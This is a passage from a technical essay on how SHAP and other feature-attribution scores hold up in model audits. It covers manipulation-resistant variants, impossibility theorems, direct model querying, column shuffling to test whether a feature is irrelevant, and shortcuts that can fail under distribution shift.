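Frye and colleagues ran a test with the opposite bias. On the drug data, they trained 1,024 models, one for every subset of the ten features, and measured how much accuracy each feature added. Conditional scores for a single model matched these gains well. The benchmark measured how much each feature reveals about the correct answer, which is also what conditional SHAP measures when a model is accurate. Neither team checked whether the scores predicted a model's behaviour on new data.

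Rozenfeld concedes that marginal SHAP makes models extrapolate, for example to someone under 16 with a driver's licence. He considers this a practical problem, caused by sparse data or by models that extrapolate badly, and thinks it can often be at least partly fixed.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that neither method is right in general, because marginal SHAP suits questions about the model and conditional SHAP suits questions about relationships in the data. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026), Günther, Szabados and colleagues want explanation providers to state which conclusions an explanation supports, so that readers don't have to work this out themselves. Readers' preferences may be a poor guide, since analysts in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* gave the top rating for clarity to a variant that draws every missing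 feature separately, which makes the off-manifold problem worse.

### Two attempted compromises

Yeh and colleagues tried to keep the model runs of marginal SHAP while giving less weight to unrealistic inputs. Their method, Joint Baseline Shapley, multiplies each output by the probability density $p$ of the input, which is a measure of how common such inputs are:

$$v(S)=f(x_S,x'_{\bar S})\,p(x_S,x'_{\bar S})$$

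Here $x'$ is a single baseline input, and another version of the method averages over many baselines. If two models differ by at most $\epsilon/p(x)$ at every input $x$, their values of $v$ differ by at most a fixed multiple of $\epsilon$. Two models can therefore disagree widely on rare inputs and still get similar scores. Yeh and colleagues prove that $v$ is the only value function that satisfies this condition and a few others, such as treating interchangeable features alike.

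They also prove that conditional SHAP lacks this guarantee, although Frye and colleagues had presented it as safe from manipulation. The two results are compatible because exact conditional SHAP ignores inputs that never occur, but when a known value is rare, it averages only over rare inputs.

In one test, the team built a census model biased by sex, then reversed the bias only on unrealistic inputs. Predictions stayed the same for over 99% of test cases. The marginal SHAP score for sex fell sharply and turned negative. The score fell by more than half under two estimates of conditional SHAP, though for one of them the team had tampered with the helper network rather than the model. The score barely changed under Joint Baseline Shapley.

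The new method needed 74 seconds of training on image data, compared with 2,976 for conditional SHAP. In a deletion test, where lower model output is better, the output averaged 0.549 with the new method, 0.504 with single-baseline SHAP, and 0.556 with conditional SHAP. The new method did best only when the score was the output multiplied by the density.

The method explains that product, which can differ greatly from the model. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, give the example of $f(x)=\exp(x_1^2/2)$ with two independent, normally distributed features. The density contains the factor $\exp(-x_1^2/2)$, which cancels the model exactly, so the only feature the model uses gets a score of zero.

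Their own method, ManifoldShap, draws fill-ins as marginal SHAP does and then throws away every combination that falls outside a chosen region $Z$:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\mid (x_S,X_{\bar S})\in Z\bigr]$$

The region is usually an estimate of where the data lie, and the auditor has to train a classifier or a density model to obtain it. If two models differ by at most $\delta$ inside $Z$, their values of $v$ also differ by at most $\delta$. Among methods of this type with such a guarantee, ManifoldShap is the closest to marginal SHAP.

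Taufiq and colleagues tested ManifoldShap on two features with a correlation of 0.85 and a model that used only feature 1. They counted how often feature 2 wrongly got the higher score among 500 cases. This happened in none of the cases with marginal SHAP, 4% with ManifoldShap, about 20% with the averaged version of Yeh and colleagues' method, and over 30% with conditional SHAP. They then made the model respond strongly to feature 2, but only outside a region holding 99.9% of the data. Marginal SHAP now ranked feature 2 first in more than half of cases. ManifoldShap did so in about 10%, the lowest figure of any method.

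They also built classifiers for criminal records and for crime rates by community. These classifiers used only race on realistic inputs and two irrelevant columns on unrealistic ones. ManifoldShap ranked race first in most cases and never ranked an irrelevant column first. The other methods ranked an irrelevant column first more often than race. But the setup favoured ManifoldShap, because the region $Z$ also marked where the classifiers switched from race to the irrelevant columns.

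Both compromises do poorly on the toy data. With (−1, −1) as the baseline and the frequencies of the four combinations in place of densities, Joint Baseline Shapley sets $v$ to −½ when neither feature is known, 0 when only one is known, and ½ when both are known. The middle value is 0 because the mixed combinations have frequency zero. Each feature therefore scores ½. ManifoldShap gives the same result if $Z$ contains only the two combinations in the audit data. Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge that their method identifies the model's real dependence less well when the data cover only a small part of the possible inputs. Perfectly correlated features are an extreme case.

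### Unrealistic at the audit, ordinary after release

Some off-manifold inputs are self-contradictory, and others just haven't come up yet. A husband who has never married will appear in the data only through an entry error, however the population changes. But an insurer that expands into a region with a lower driving age will have 15-year-old customers with driver's licences. In the toy example, (+1, −1) makes up a quarter of cases once the correlation disappears.

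Frye and colleagues argue against running neural networks on spliced, off-manifold inputs because the networks are known to cope badly with distribution shift. An auditor who expects a shift has reason, on the same grounds, to test the model on the spliced inputs that could occur later.

ManifoldShap allows this, because $Z$ can be any region of interest. If the auditor in the toy example adds the two mixed combinations to $Z$, the scores return to 1 and 0. But she has to know in advance that these combinations will occur. If she instead defined $Z$ with a classifier trained to recognise the audit data, the classifier would exclude them.

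Marginal SHAP does query them, but it then averages the outputs. Let $a$ be a model's output at (+1, −1) and $b$ its output at (−1, +1), and suppose the model is right on the audit data. The marginal scores at (+1, +1) are

$$\phi_1=\frac12+\frac{a-b}{4},\qquad \phi_2=\frac12-\frac{a-b}{4}$$

Only the difference between $a$ and $b$ affects the scores. A model that outputs the smaller of the two features has $a=b=-1$, and one that outputs the larger has $a=b=+1$. Both models get scores of ½ and ½, although they disagree on every input where the features differ. The audit ran both models on those inputs, so the raw outputs showed the disagreement before averaging removed it.

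Larger audits discard much more, such as the hundreds of model runs behind each applicant's 21 scores in AlMarri and colleagues' credit audit. An auditor could save these runs, pick out the combinations of feature values that could plausibly occur after release, and look at the model's outputs for them. This would use SHAP to generate test inputs, but the auditor would still need to determine the correct outputs.

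## Inferring a model's response from its scores

The model that outputs the larger of the two toy features is a logical OR, since it outputs +1 if either feature is +1. The model that outputs the smaller is an AND, which outputs +1 only if both features are +1. The two models are correct on all the audit data and have the same marginal SHAP scores. Suppose they decide loan applications and +1 means approval. If the correlation between the features breaks and all four combinations become equally common, OR approves 75% of applicants and AND approves 25%.

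If $a$ is again a model's output at (+1, −1) and $b$ its output at (−1, +1), the marginal score of feature 1 at (+1, +1) is $(2+a-b)/4$. The average output after the correlation breaks is $(1-1+a+b)/4=(a+b)/4$. The score reveals only $a-b$, but forecasting the average output requires $a+b$. Scoring the only other case in the audit data, (−1, −1), doesn't help, because it gives the same number with the opposite sign. Conditional SHAP never runs the model on (+1, −1) or (−1, +1), so its scores don't depend on $a$ or $b$ at all.

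| Model | $a$ | $b$ | Marginal scores at (+1, +1) | Conditional scores at (+1, +1) | Approvals after the break |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | +1 | −1 | 1 and 0 | ½ and ½ | 50% |
| Feature 2 | −1 | +1 | 0 and 1 | ½ and ½ | 50% |
| OR | +1 | +1 | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ | 75% |
| AND | −1 | −1 | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ | 25% |

A wider baseline would distinguish OR from AND. If all four combinations are equally common in the baseline, then by completeness the scores at (+1, +1) sum to $1-(a+b)/4$, and each feature scores ¼ under OR and ¾ under AND. But an auditor who knows to add the mixed inputs to the baseline could also run the model on them directly.

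The problem gets much worse with more features. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) point out in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* that the SHAP scores for one input give $d$ equations, one per feature, for $2^d-1$ unknown averages of the model's output. The 21 features in AlMarri and colleagues' loan data give 21 equations for 2,097,151 unknowns.

### A proof that scores can be no better than guessing

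Bilodeau and colleagues turn the auditor's problem into a hypothesis test. They fix one input, one feature, and a small range of values around the feature's current value. The auditor has to decide between two accounts of how the output behaves within that range, for example that it rises with the feature or that it falls. She looks at the attribution scores and answers "rises" with some probability $p$, which can depend on the scores in any way she likes. Her sensitivity is the lowest $p$ over all the rising models she might face, and her specificity is the lowest $1-p$ over all the falling ones. If the attribution method is complete and linear, then

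$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Random guessing already reaches this bound. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear, where linear means that the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of the two models' scores. For a model that uses a single feature, both methods give that feature a score equal to the model's output minus its average output on the baseline.

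The lender's model illustrates the proof. Suppose half the people in the baseline earn 40 thousand and half earn 60 thousand, and the output is 0.8 at an income of 40 and 1.2 at an income of 60. The average output is 1.0, so an applicant who earns 60 gets a score of +0.2. Any curve through those two points gives her the same score. One such curve is a straight line that rises by 0.02 per thousand. Another climbs steeply to 1.3 at an income of 55 and then falls by 0.02 per thousand, passing through 1.2 at 60 and reaching 1.1 at 65. A rule that depends only on the score must treat the two curves alike. If it outputs "rises" with probability $p$, it is right about the first curve with probability $p$ and about the second with probability $1-p$. Including more models can only lower these probabilities in the worst case.

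The proof needs two assumptions to generalize this construction. The baseline must put some weight on values outside the small range around the input, as it does here on an income of 40. The class of possible models must also include functions made of several straight pieces, so that a curve can behave one way near the input and bend elsewhere to reach the required average output. Neural networks easily meet this second requirement. Seeing the scores of the other features doesn't help the auditor, because adding the same functions of those features to both curves still gives the two models the same score for every feature.

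The theorem assumes that features take continuous values, so the OR and AND example is only an analogy. It also covers only marginal SHAP, and Bilodeau and colleagues leave conditional SHAP to future work. But the two methods give the same scores when the features are independent, so conditional SHAP can't be reliable in general either.

### Results on average and on trained networks

An auditor might settle for being right most of the time instead of requiring a guarantee that covers the least favourable model, so Bilodeau and colleagues also calculate an average error rate for a simple family of models. The sign of the score gives the wrong direction between 25% and 50% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, although their proof, which assumes a baseline mean of zero, puts the lower figure at 28.6%. If errors were equally common among rising and falling models, sensitivity and specificity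 would add up to between 100% and 143%. At 143%, the sign is better than guessing, but an auditor using it would still get the direction wrong for more than one feature in four.

They then trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets and explained 20 test inputs. One task was recourse, which means working out whether someone should raise or lower a feature to get a better output. The other was detecting spurious features, which means working out whether the output responds to a feature at all near the input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost all of these tests.

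Simpler methods, including the plain gradient at the input and LIME, sometimes did better on the tabular data. LIME fits a linear model to the outputs on altered copies of the input. Neither method has to satisfy completeness, so the theorem does not apply to them. The gradient would also distinguish the two income curves, since it is +0.02 for one and −0.02 for the other.

But gradients can be uninformative too. Günther and colleagues consider functions that follow a straight line except for tiny, steep wiggles. The wiggles hardly change the output, but they can give the gradient any value at a particular input, so an auditor can learn little about the line from the gradient there. They also prove that gradients become informative once an auditor knows that the model's slope is limited and can't change too quickly.

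The tests used a small sample, twenty inputs per dataset, and covered only responses near those inputs. But the models were ordinary trained networks, not ones built to fool the attribution methods, which suggests the theorem matters beyond contrived cases.

### Simple models and extra knowledge

*Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* argues that a counterexample does not by itself make a method useless. The pragmatic test is whether using the method does more good than harm, and settling that would require a representative sample of real applications and a way to measure success. In the meantime, the post relies on the experience that different explanation methods usually give a coherent picture of the same model. That is weak support, because SHAP and Integrated Gradients agreed almost perfectly on Mamalakis and colleagues' climate maps, and here both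 were near chance.

A better reply starts from what the auditor already knows about the model. If she knows it is linear, she can calculate a feature's coefficient from a single score and the baseline mean, and that coefficient determines how the output responds to the feature everywhere.

She can also learn a lot about some nonlinear models by scoring more than one input. The two income curves get the same score at an income of 60, but at 65 the rising curve scores 1.3 − 1.0 = +0.3 and the falling one 1.1 − 1.0 = +0.1. If she plots the score against income for many applicants, she gets the whole curve, shifted up or down by a constant. This works for any generalized additive model (GAM), which is a sum of separate curves, one for each feature. The impossibility theorem applies to reading a single explanation, so it doesn't rule out learning an additive model's response by auditing many cases.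 But she can't recover the curve if she keeps only the aggregate SHAP value, because it averages the absolute scores.

Interactions between features make a model's response harder to infer from its scores. *Shapley Sets* (2023) gives the example of $f=x_1+2x_2x_3$, with independent features that all average zero. At the input (1, 1, 1), SHAP gives every feature a score of 1, because it splits the 2 from the product equally between features 2 and 3. But raising feature 1 by 0.1 raises the output by 0.1, while raising feature 2 by 0.1 raises it by 0.2. Plotting feature 2's scores against its values for many inputs doesn't produce a single curve either, because the score, $x_2x_3$, also depends on feature 3.

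Enouen and Liu (2025) prove in *InstaSHAP* that, given a set of possible models, conditional SHAP can settle every hypothesis about them if and only if none of the models contains an interaction. Their definition of an interaction includes redundancy, where two features carry the same information. As a practical check, they suggest training a GAM on the same data. If it matches the original model's accuracy or its predictions, SHAP can generally be trusted on that dataset. On many tabular datasets, additive models that allow at most pairs of features to interact perform as well as any other model. But in an experiment on classifying birds in photographs, Enouen and Liu found a large gap between GAMs and the black box.

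The check is easier to pass than the theorem's condition, and the toy data pass it. The additive model $(x_1+x_2)/2$ agrees with both OR and AND on every audit case, yet an auditor can't tell OR from AND by their scores. Enouen and Liu's results point to the reason, since they prove that when features are correlated, some GAMs fall outside the class on which conditional SHAP succeeds. An auditor worried about broken correlations could also compare the GAM with the original model on mixed inputs. At (+1, −1) the additive model outputs 0, OR outputs +1 and AND outputs −1, so she would notice the problem.

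Günther and colleagues treat extra knowledge differently. They start with all the models that an auditor considers possible and keep those that give the right output at the explained input. They call the explanation informative if it narrows this set further, meaning that the remaining models are less able to fit random labels. This is a weak requirement, because even a tiny reduction counts.

SHAP fails this test for decision trees of unlimited depth. A marginal SHAP score depends only on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with the explained input. When features are continuous, a new applicant will almost never exactly match the explained applicant on any feature, and a deep tree can put her in a tiny leaf of her own with any output. Trees of limited depth don't have enough leaves to do this everywhere, so SHAP becomes informative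 for them. GAMs built from trees of unlimited depth also fail, even though they have no interactions, because the test uses the explanation of a single input.

Günther and colleagues also prove that SHAP can be uninformative when all the data lie on a diagonal, as they do in the toy example. One can then change a model's scores as desired by altering its outputs at points off the diagonal, without changing any output on the data.

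These conditions favour models that an auditor could have understood anyway. Jessica Hullman (2023), in *Explainable AI works, but only when we don't need it*, describes a talk in which Ulrike von Luxburg, one of Günther's co-authors, made this point. Adding scores for pairs of features, then triples and so on, recovers more complicated models exactly, but the explanation soon becomes too long to read. For the toy data one extra number would be enough. The pair's joint effect at (+1, +1) is

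$$v(\{1,2\})-v(\{1\})-v(\{2\})+v(\varnothing)=-\frac{a+b}{2}$$

which is −1 for OR and +1 for AND. The loan data would need 210 such numbers for pairs alone, and nothing guarantees that a model trained on them stops at pairs.

### From nearby responses to distribution shift

The impossibility theorem covers small changes around one input. After a distribution shift, the model may face inputs far from any the auditor explained, but the idea behind the proof still applies. For example, one of the lender's two earlier models stopped rewarding income at 60 and the other did not. Both gave an applicant at 60 the same score because no one in the baseline earned more.

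Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, prove a more general version for eight explanation methods, including Integrated Gradients and a standard form of SHAP. They show that each method fits a linear model to the original model in some neighbourhood of the input, and that the methods differ in the neighbourhood they use and how they measure the fit. If even the best linear model is off by $D$ at the input where it fits worst, then any explanation, however accurate in its own neighbourhood, is off by at least $D$ somewhere in another neighbourhood. For the lender's capped model, the line 0.02 × income fits perfectly up to an income of 60 and is too high above that.

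This result alone should not alarm an auditor much, because the proof finds one bad input and then builds a neighbourhood that contains it, and that input may never turn up after release. Han and colleagues sensibly conclude that one should choose the neighbourhood before the method. For an audit, that means naming the inputs one expects after the shift.

Other parts of the theorem do not carry over. It is about how the output responds, and an auditor may care more about whether the output will be right. The toy models show how different these can be. Suppose she knows that the correct answer will follow feature 1 after the correlation breaks. A model's accuracy on the mixed inputs is then

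$$\frac12\left[\frac{1+a}{2}+\frac{1-b}{2}\right]=\frac{2+a-b}{4}$$

which is exactly the marginal score of feature 1. It is 100% for the model that uses feature 1, 50% for OR and AND, and zero for the model that uses feature 2. If she reviews 25 models of each kind and flags every one that scores less than 1 on feature 1, she catches all 75 that will lose accuracy and raises no false alarms. The same scores leave her unable to say whether OR will approve too many people or too few.

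This success depends on knowing which feature will determine the correct answer. Suppose instead that applicants will deserve approval only when both features are +1. AND would still be right about every applicant, while OR would be wrong about every mixed applicant, even though the two models' scores would still be identical.

The theorem removes the most obvious reason to expect attribution scores to predict which models will break, which is that an auditor can infer from a feature's score how the model will respond when that feature changes. It doesn't prove that scores fail as predictors, but using them as warnings now has to be justified by evidence from real models after real shifts.

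Retraining adds another difficulty, because the model in use next year may not be the one in the audit. According to *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), when equally good models rank correlated features in opposite orders, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stay the same across them, and put every pair of features in order. The toy models that use feature 1 and feature 2 are such a pair. They do equally well on the audit data, but the marginal scores for features 1 and 2 are 1 and 0 in the first model and 0 and 1 in the second. Both sets of scores are accurate, so the conflict doesn't come from errors in SHAP's arithmetic. One workaround is to score an ensemble of models instead of a single one. Averaging the two toy models' scores gives ½ for each feature, which is stable but describes neither model.

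### Querying the model directly

An auditor who wants to know how a model responds to a feature can change the feature and look at the output. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many random changes she needs to try. Let $\varepsilon$ be the smallest change in output that matters to her, $\delta$ the width of the range of values she searches, and $L$ the Lipschitz constant, meaning the most the output can change per unit of change in the feature. With $n$ random queries, the sensitivity is at least

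$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

If the output changes by $\varepsilon$ at some value in the range, the change can't drop back to zero within a distance of $\varepsilon/L$ on either side, because the slope is at most $L$. The change is therefore nonzero over a stretch of width $2\varepsilon/L$, and a random query lands in it with probability $2\varepsilon/(L\delta)$. With $L=1$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, that probability is 40%, and five queries find a change about 92% of the time.

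The formula applies to the rule in the paper's appendix, which flags any change in output above zero. The main text describes flagging only changes above $\varepsilon$, and the guarantee fails for that rule because the change might exceed $\varepsilon$ only in a range of inputs so narrow that random queries would almost never land there. In practice, the appendix's rule will flag almost every feature, because a neural network's output nearly always changes a little when an input does.

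A compromise is to flag only changes above $\varepsilon/2$. The stretch of the range where a query can detect the change is then half as wide, so five queries detect 67% of the changes that matter and eleven detect 91%, while changes below 0.005 are no longer flagged. The calculation also assumes that the largest change lies well inside the range. If it lies at the edge, half the stretch falls outside, and even the original rule detects only about 67% with five queries. Evenly spaced queries avoid this problem, and three of them across the range are certain to detect some change if the output changes by 0.01 anywhere in it.

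Five queries for each of the 21 features would take 105 model runs, compared with the 440 or so that AlMarri and colleagues used for each loan. The results would also come with a guarantee about how the model responds, provided that $L$ is known. It usually isn't, and the guarantee is sensitive to its value. With $L=10$, five queries detect only 18% of changes, and it takes 63 to return to 92%.

Changing one feature at a time can also miss interactions. At (−1, −1), AND keeps its output of −1 when either feature changes alone and flips only when both change. Searching over several features jointly solves this, but the cost grows quickly, because a random query now has to land in the right stretch for all of them at once. For $k$ features the sensitivity becomes

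$$1-\left(1-\left(\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^k\right)^n$$

With ten features and the original settings, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that roughly 20,000 queries are needed. The formula gives a sensitivity of about 88% for that number, and reaching 90% takes about 22,000. A grid with three values per feature would be certain to detect a change but needs 59,049 queries. Any of these totals is practical for a small model that answers a query in a fraction of a millisecond, but none is close to practical for a large language model with thousands of words in its input.

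Distribution shift makes the search harder still, because the auditor has to look farther from the cases she has. If she widens the range for each feature from 0.05 to 0.5, she needs 63 queries to reach a sensitivity of 92% for one feature, and about 220 trillion to reach 90% for ten features together. She can search that far for only one or two features at a time, so she has to know in advance which ones are likely to change.

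## Deciding that a feature does not matter

An auditor could shorten that search by ruling out features the model ignores, and a tiny aggregate SHAP value seems to indicate such a feature. Bhattacharjee and colleagues list ten scientific studies from 2022 to 2024 that rank or interpret features by their aggregate values. Researchers picked 4 of 32 features to examine more closely in one study of wastewater treatment, and 20 of 48 in one on ageing. Researchers were more careful about dropping the remaining features altogether. In the hospital audit, Cho and colleagues left discharge-related words in the training notes if the words had low aggregate values.

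If a feature never changes the output, its marginal SHAP value is zero, a property that *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls uninformativeness. But a feature with a SHAP value of zero can still change the output. It may raise the output when some features are known and lower it when others are, and these effects can cancel when SHAP averages them. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) point out this possibility in *Null importance* but do not claim that it is common.

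A zero score at a single input is even weaker evidence that a feature does not matter. Enouen and Liu consider a model that adds $\cos(2\pi x_1)$ to a term for a second feature. The first feature scores zero at $x_1=0.25$, but its score reaches 1 and −1 at other inputs. Averaging absolute scores over many inputs would show that this feature matters, but it doesn't detect every feature that does.

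### Zero on every data point

Bhattacharjee and colleagues built a model for data that lie on a two-dimensional ring. The model's output varies with feature 1, yet the marginal SHAP value of feature 1 is zero at every point on the ring.

They found the model with a linear program, which works because SHAP values are linear in the model's outputs. They divided the plane into a grid and required the score of feature 1 to be zero in every cell on the ring. The program then maximized the difference between the outputs for two inputs with the same feature 2 but different values of feature 1. It could assign any outputs to the cells off the ring, where there are no data.

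A version with four data points is small enough to check by hand. Suppose the audit data contain (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) equally often, and the model is

$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1(1-4x_2^2)$$

On all four points the output equals feature 1. At the corners, such as (1, 1), the output is −3 times feature 1, but no corner occurs in the data. For the case (1, 0), the values of $v$ are as follows:

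| Known features | Outputs that go into the average | $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, −1, 0 and 0, equally often | 0 |
| Feature 1 | 1 half the time, −3 half the time | −1 |
| Feature 2 | 0 half the time, 1 and −1 a quarter each | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Feature 1 lowers the output by 1 when it comes first and raises it by 1 when it comes second, so its SHAP value is zero. At (−1, 0) the signs are reversed and its SHAP value is again zero. At the other two points, every value of $v$ is zero. The aggregate SHAP value of feature 1 is therefore zero, and that of feature 2 is ½. An auditor who discarded feature 1 and kept feature 2 would be keeping the wrong one, because the output on her data equals feature 1.

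The off-manifold outputs cause this. If the model also output feature 1 at the corners, feature 1 would score 1 at (1, 0). If the two features became independent after release but each kept its old frequencies, a quarter of cases would be corners, where the model would respond to feature 1 in the opposite direction and three times as strongly.

Both examples are contrived, and it is unclear how often a feature's influence is this well hidden in trained models. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) offer indirect evidence in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*. They trained 85 models on California house prices and 85 on wine quality, and kept those whose error was within 15% of the best, which left 16 for housing and 27 for wine. They then changed the features that SHAP had scored as nearly irrelevant. On average, 33% of these features in the housing data and 28% in the wine data shifted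 the prediction or the explanation by more than a set tolerance. When random scores replaced SHAP's, the figure was 100%.

These percentages probably overstate the problem, because a shift in the explanation counts even if the prediction hardly moves. Spieker and colleagues also note that every feature in these datasets, even the lowest-ranked, may matter somewhat.

### Shuffling the columns

Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose computing the scores on what they call the extended distribution, $\mu^*=\prod_i\mu_i$. It draws each feature $i$ independently from its marginal distribution $\mu_i$, so each value of a feature appears as often as it does in the data. For the four-point example, this gives all nine combinations of −1, 0 and 1.

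They prove that a model ignores a feature throughout the extended distribution if and only if the feature's SHAP value is zero at every input there. The general proof takes some heavy algebra, but for two features it is short. If feature 1 always scores zero, the SHAP formula rearranges to

$$f(x_1,x_2)=v(\varnothing)+v_2(x_2)-v_1(x_1)$$

where $v_1(x_1)$ is the average output when only feature 1 is known, and $v_2(x_2)$ is the same for feature 2. Now hold $x_1$ fixed and average both sides over feature 2. The left side becomes $v_1(x_1)$ and the right side becomes a constant minus $v_1(x_1)$, so $v_1$ must be constant. The output then depends only on feature 2. The averaging step uses combinations that may be missing from the data, which is why zeros on the data alone are not enough.

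Real scores are rarely exactly zero, so a second theorem covers small ones. Suppose the model has $d$ features and outputs between 0 and 1, and the aggregate SHAP value of feature $i$ on the extended distribution is at most $\epsilon$. Then some function $g$ that does not use feature $i$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu^*}\bigl[(f(X)-g(X))^2\bigr]\le d^2\epsilon$$

The factor $d^2$ makes this guarantee weak. AlMarri and colleagues' loan data have 21 features, so $d^2$ is 441, and an aggregate value of 0.001 gives a bound of 0.44. That bound is uninformative, because a function that always outputs ½ is within 0.25 of any such model. The aggregate value would have to be below about 0.0006 for the theorem to be useful to the auditor.

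The proof contains a better bound, in which the root-mean-square difference between $f$ and $g$ is at most $d$ times the feature's root-mean-square SHAP score. If every score is about 0.001 in size, the difference is at most 0.021, or about two percentage points of predicted probability. An auditor who wants to discard features should therefore average the squared scores as well as the absolute ones. The factor $d$ arises because SHAP splits the effect of an interaction equally among the features involved, so a feature's score may reflect as little as $1/d$ of its effect.

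Most auditors use an approximation called KernelSHAP, which fits a linear regression to the model's outputs on a sample of feature subsets. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove a similar result for KernelSHAP, which holds even when it approximates the true SHAP values poorly. The bound is $d^2(\epsilon+\eta)$, where $\eta$ is the gap between the aggregate value on the sample and the value it would approach with unlimited data. They cite theory and experiments suggesting that $\eta$ is small, but $d^2$ multiplies it too. With 21 features, a gap of 0.001 adds about 0.44 to the bound, which is enough to make it useless.

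The procedure is easy and doesn't require changing the SHAP software. The auditor shuffles each column of her data separately, which breaks every correlation but keeps each column's values. She then runs SHAP with the shuffled table as both the baseline and the set of inputs to explain, and averages the absolute scores. In the four-point example, the aggregate value of feature 1 rises from zero to ½, because feature 1 scores 2 or −2 at the corners, which make up a quarter of the shuffled rows.

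### OR and AND after shuffling

Shuffling the columns gives the wider baseline, in which all four combinations of +1 and −1 are equally common, and this separates the loan models OR and AND. For OR at (+1, −1), the average output is ½ with nothing known, 1 with only feature 1 known, 0 with only feature 2 known, and 1 with both known. Feature 1 adds ½ if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so its score is the average, ¾. Feature 2 adds −½ if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its score is −¼. The other scores are calculated in the same way.

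| Input | Scores under OR | Scores under AND |
|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1) | ¼ and ¼ | ¾ and ¾ |
| (+1, −1) | ¾ and −¼ | ¼ and −¾ |
| (−1, +1) | −¼ and ¾ | −¾ and ¼ |
| (−1, −1) | −¾ and −¾ | −¼ and −¼ |

An auditor can tell the models apart from the individual scores, but not from the aggregate values alone, which are ½ for both features in both models, just as they were before shuffling. She can correctly conclude from the aggregate values that neither feature is safe to discard, but she still needs the raw outputs to find out which model would approve more applicants after the correlation breaks.

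### A direct test on the same rows

The shuffled table also allows a simpler test of irrelevance. For each row, the auditor redraws feature $i$ from its column, runs the model again, and records how much the output changes. Half the mean squared change is

$$\tau_i=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu^*}\bigl[(f(X'_i,X_{-i})-f(X))^2\bigr]$$

where $X'_i$ is the new value and $X_{-i}$ stands for the other features. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, discuss this quantity as a "total index".

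On shuffled data, $\tau_i$ equals the mean squared error of the best substitute that does not use feature $i$. With the other features fixed, half the mean squared difference between the outputs for two independent draws of feature $i$ is the variance of the output, which is the error of the best constant guess. So $\tau_i$ measures the error that the SHAP theorem only bounds. It takes two model runs per row and has no factor of $d^2$. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that better methods than SHAP exist for eliminating features, and they offer their correction to people who already use SHAP for this purpose.

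An average can still hide a large effect on a few inputs. In a medical example, Günther and colleagues vary the age of each of a patient's 50 nearest neighbours in the data, and their explanation card reports the largest and smallest changes in the predicted risk of heart disease. A narrow range would be good evidence that the model hardly uses age for patients like this one, at least at the ages tried.

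### What a clearance covers

Shuffling produces new combinations of existing values but no new values. If a lender's model uses income only above 60 thousand, and no applicant in the audit earned more than that, income scores zero whether or not the attribution method uses shuffling. A column that never varied in the audit data, such as a central bank's interest rate during a quiet year, also scores zero, even if the model would respond strongly to a change. Auditors should be most cautious about concluding that features like these do not matter.

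The average difference on shuffled data can also be small even when the difference is large on inputs that are rare there. A mean squared difference of 0.01 could come from a difference of 1 on 1% of the rows, and a shift could make those rows common. Even combinations of feature values that occur in the original data can be rare after shuffling. If 21 yes-or-no features always agreed, with each answer equally common, only about one shuffled row in a million would match a combination in the original data. An auditor whose features are strongly correlated should therefore run the direct test on the unshuffled rows as well.

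Shuffling can also make a harmless feature look important. In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) generated answers that depended only on feature 1, and gave feature 2 a correlation of 0.9 with it. They trained random forests, which average many decision trees, on 200 data points each. The forests' outputs followed feature 1 fairly closely in regions with training data, but depended on both features elsewhere. Shuffling creates points in those other regions, so a test on shuffled data would flag feature 2 as important.

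The warning is correct if such inputs become common after release, because the forest does respond to feature 2 on them. But some inputs will never become common, such as the pregnant men created by shuffling in an example from Hooker and Mentch. A feature that matters only for inputs like these is harmless, but an auditor who follows the test will keep it.

One response is to restrict the shuffling so that it preserves correlations, as Borgonovo and colleagues recommend. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) describes a simple version, which shuffles one feature only among rows with similar values of another, and warns that this approach can badly underrate correlated features. In the toy data, the two features always agree, so shuffling either one among rows with the same value of the other changes nothing. Both features would look irrelevant in every model,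 including the one that outputs feature 1. An auditor worried about broken correlations is better off shuffling freely and then leaving out the combinations she knows to be impossible. The SHAP theorems no longer apply to the remaining combinations, but the changes in output still show how the model responds to them.

"Irrelevant" can also mean that a model retrained without the feature would be just as accurate. Raskutti and colleagues distinguish this from the claim that a given model ignores the feature. In one of their simulations, the features came in nearly identical pairs that together determined the answer. A remove-and-retrain test assigned little importance to any of them, because the retrained model could use the other feature in the pair. The toy features are also interchangeable on the audit data, so a lender could drop either one and retrain without losing accuracy there. If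 the correlation then broke and the correct answer followed the dropped feature, the retrained model would be wrong half the time.

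## Looking for shortcuts that may fail after deployment

The most worrying features a model uses are shortcuts, which predict the right answer in training but have no lasting connection to it. In a collection of X-rays, for example, a hospital's text tag may appear mostly on images of sick patients. If a model relies on the tag, its accuracy should fall when the tag is no longer associated with illness. An auditor who finds the shortcut can forecast this fall and test the forecast on later data.

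A simple formula gives the size of the fall. Suppose a model follows the shortcut in a share $r$ of cases and is right in a share $c$ of the others. If the shortcut gives the correct answer in a share $q$ of the cases where the model follows it, then

$$\text{accuracy}=rq+(1-r)c$$

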